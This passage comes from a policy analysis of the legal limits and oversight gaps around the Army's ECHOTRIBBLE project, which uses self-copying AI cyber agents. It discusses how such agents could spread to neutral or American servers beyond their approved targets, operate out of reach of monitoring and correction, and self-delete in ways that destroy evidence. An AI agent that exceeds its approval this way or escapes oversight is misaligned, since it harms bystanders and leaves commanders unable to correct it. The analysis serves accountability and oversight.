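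Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data is not an "object", so deleting a company's files would not be an attack unless the deletion also stopped a system from working or endangered people. The Red Cross objects that this would leave tax, medical and bank records with less protection than the paper files they replaced.

Some protections don't depend on how "attack" is defined. If planners can foresee that a shutdown will injure people, for instance by disrupting a water plant's chemical dosing, the operation is an attack even if the computer is offline only briefly. The Geneva Conventions, which the United States has ratified, also require forces to respect and protect hospitals at all times. The Pentagon's manual does not permit an operation against civilians merely because it falls short of an attack.

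The same disagreement affects which spillover planners must count. Under the Pentagon's manual, they generally need not weigh a minor, brief loss of internet service to civilians, or the business companies lose as a result. The Tallinn experts included damage that an attack causes on its way to the target, which is what Anderson fears. On either view, planners would probably not have to count an hour of slow internet, but they would have to count a week without surgical systems.

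### Machines in neutral countries and in the United States

Hague Convention V of 1907, which binds the United States, forbids countries at war from moving troops or munitions across a neutral country. It also lets neutral countries leave their telegraph and telephone lines open to both sides. The Pentagon's manual relies on the second rule to conclude that a force may route even a cyber weapon through a neutral country's public network if the weapon has no destructive effects there. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a cyber weapon in transit is more like a message or a shipment of munitions.

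Neither comparison fully covers a self-copying agent. A copy that installs itself on a Swiss company's server and plans its next break-in there is operating from neutral territory, not just passing through it like data crossing a Swiss router. The Tallinn Manual prohibits that, and the Pentagon's exception for public networks does not obviously cover it.

Domestic law, rather than the law of neutrality, protects American companies. The main anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no explicit exemption for military attacks. A 2018 statute lets the military act against Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian cyber campaigns, but only "in foreign cyberspace". An accidental copy on an American server would probably not be a crime, because the anti-hacking law punishes intentional access. The legal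 position would be less clear if an agent's logs showed that it had recognised an American network and entered it.

The US government could also deal with Anderson's hijacked utility by getting a warrant to remove the malware. In an operation announced in January 2024, a judge reviewed the FBI's plan and issued warrants before the FBI deleted Chinese hackers' malware, and only the malware, from hundreds of American routers. If the Army's agent damaged the utility, the owner might struggle to recover its losses, because the law that allows claims against the government excludes those arising from discretionary decisions and wartime combat.

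### Legal review, estimates and approval

The Pentagon has required lawyers to review new weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol imposed a similar duty on its members. Each service decides which hacking tools need a review, since not all of them count as weapons. The services generally define a weapon as something meant to injure people or to damage, destroy or disable property. An agent meant to disable its target fits that definition, so ECHOTRIBBLE very probably needs a review, which in the Army is the Judge Advocate General's responsibility.

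The duty to review covers the intended acquisition or modification of a weapon, but CFIC's competition leads first to a prototype. It is therefore unclear whether the Army will consult lawyers before the prototype work or only before it adopts the product. The duty to review modifications is also based on the assumption that a weapon stays the same between modifications. A model that writes new code for each device would change the weapon during the mission, after the lawyers had finished their review. A fixed menu of tested actions would give the lawyers something stable to assess.

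A law passed in 2017 requires the Pentagon to report the combined results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons to Congress every quarter, and to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of using one. The law makes exceptions for training and covert action. The notices are not public, so the lack of a published review of ECHOTRIBBLE is only weak evidence that none exists.

Before an operation, planners estimate its collateral effects. A glossary that the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2010 rated these effects high, medium, low or none. "High" included a reasonable probability of death, serious injury or serious harm to a nation's economy or public safety, and effects on civilian computers and networks also counted. The current procedure may differ. Planners of an air strike can start from the known blast of a bomb, but for a self-copying agent they would need to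 know its error rate, how many further copies a stray copy would make and everyone who depends on the target.

ARCYBER's governance board could not authorise a foreign attack by itself. The command supplies forces to US Cyber Command, and the authority for offensive operations comes from the president. A 2012 directive, which Edward Snowden leaked, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage to property. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a classified memorandum that lets him delegate more decisions to the defence secretary, who can pass them to commanders. These rules may have changed again since. An approval covers a particular operation, so an agent that entered an unrelated company's network would exceed that approval.

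### Directive 3000.09 and its exclusion

The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomous weapons would not cover the ECHOTRIBBLE agents. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version, *DoDD 3000.09*, had the same exclusion. As Lawfare explains, the directive bans no type of weapon. It adds a layer of scrutiny, which cyberspace capabilities avoid, but they are still subject to the law of war and the ordinary weapons review.

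The exclusion may not last. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending that summer, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which also found it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps fit in the directive's categories. No new text seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the latest known wording is from 2023, and it excludes ECHOTRIBBLE.

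Several of the directive's standards would suit the project well. Reviewers must verify that a weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and that it stops or requests further instructions if it can't. An agent on an air-gapped system couldn't request instructions, so it would have to stop. Reviewers must also check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets.

Removing the exclusion would still not guarantee a senior review. The directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and the Army could argue that disabling a computer fits that description. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are also exempt. ECHOTRIBBLE might qualify if its triggers named one server, but not if they described a kind of machine, because a general class of targets does not count as a selection under the directive.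 The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

### Oversight in 2026

| Policy or body | Does it apply to ECHOTRIBBLE? |
|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | Yes, in general terms, once the Army adopts the agents |
| Responsible AI programme | Yes, in principle, because it covers AI across the Pentagon |
| Pentagon cyber strategy | Not shown |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Not shown; its stated mission concerns unmanned systems |
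| Senate committee's rules on military AI | Not unless Congress enacts them |

The most relevant requirement is in the presidential memorandum, which says the Pentagon must assure that all the AI it adopts is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". An agent that sends few reports and works where no signal can reach it would be hard to reconcile with that definition, though officials might argue that a short expiry date makes correction unnecessary. The memorandum also forbids arrangements that let a company disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a contractor could not secretly keep its own recall key.

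The memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce any of this. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command instead of external regulators. It also called for a classified annex, which may contain rules on offensive agents.

Policy is meanwhile moving towards wider use of AI agents. The White House's cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. In September the Pentagon was about to issue its own strategy, and officials had previewed an emphasis on offensive operations and AI, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. The preview, as reported, included no rule on agents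 that copy themselves.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is unlikely to supply one soon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that a memo of 30 November describes its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component of the command. The Army's component could later take an interest in software agents, but an ECHOTRIBBLE prototype could arrive months before the command is ready.

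Congress may add firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require humans to be able to supervise and shut down autonomous weapons and military AI, and would require these systems to keep records of how they select targets. It would also create a repository for failures and near misses, which could preserve evidence that a self-deleting agent would otherwise destroy. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would write the existing review process into law. That process does not cover cyber agents, and they would remain exempt if lawmakers kept its current scope. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work as intended, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

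The Pentagon puts its ethical principles for AI into practice through its Responsible AI programme. One principle requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which amounts to a kill switch. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It found that the central office writes guidance and the services carry it out, so the Army would largely be responsible for applying the principle to its own agents.

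The central office is also understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, on the council's role and staffing.

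GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. ECHOTRIBBLE is not reported to be among the ten, and such a small selection cannot show how common these gaps are among the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted. It does show that a project can be subject to the principles even when none of its requirements put them into effect.
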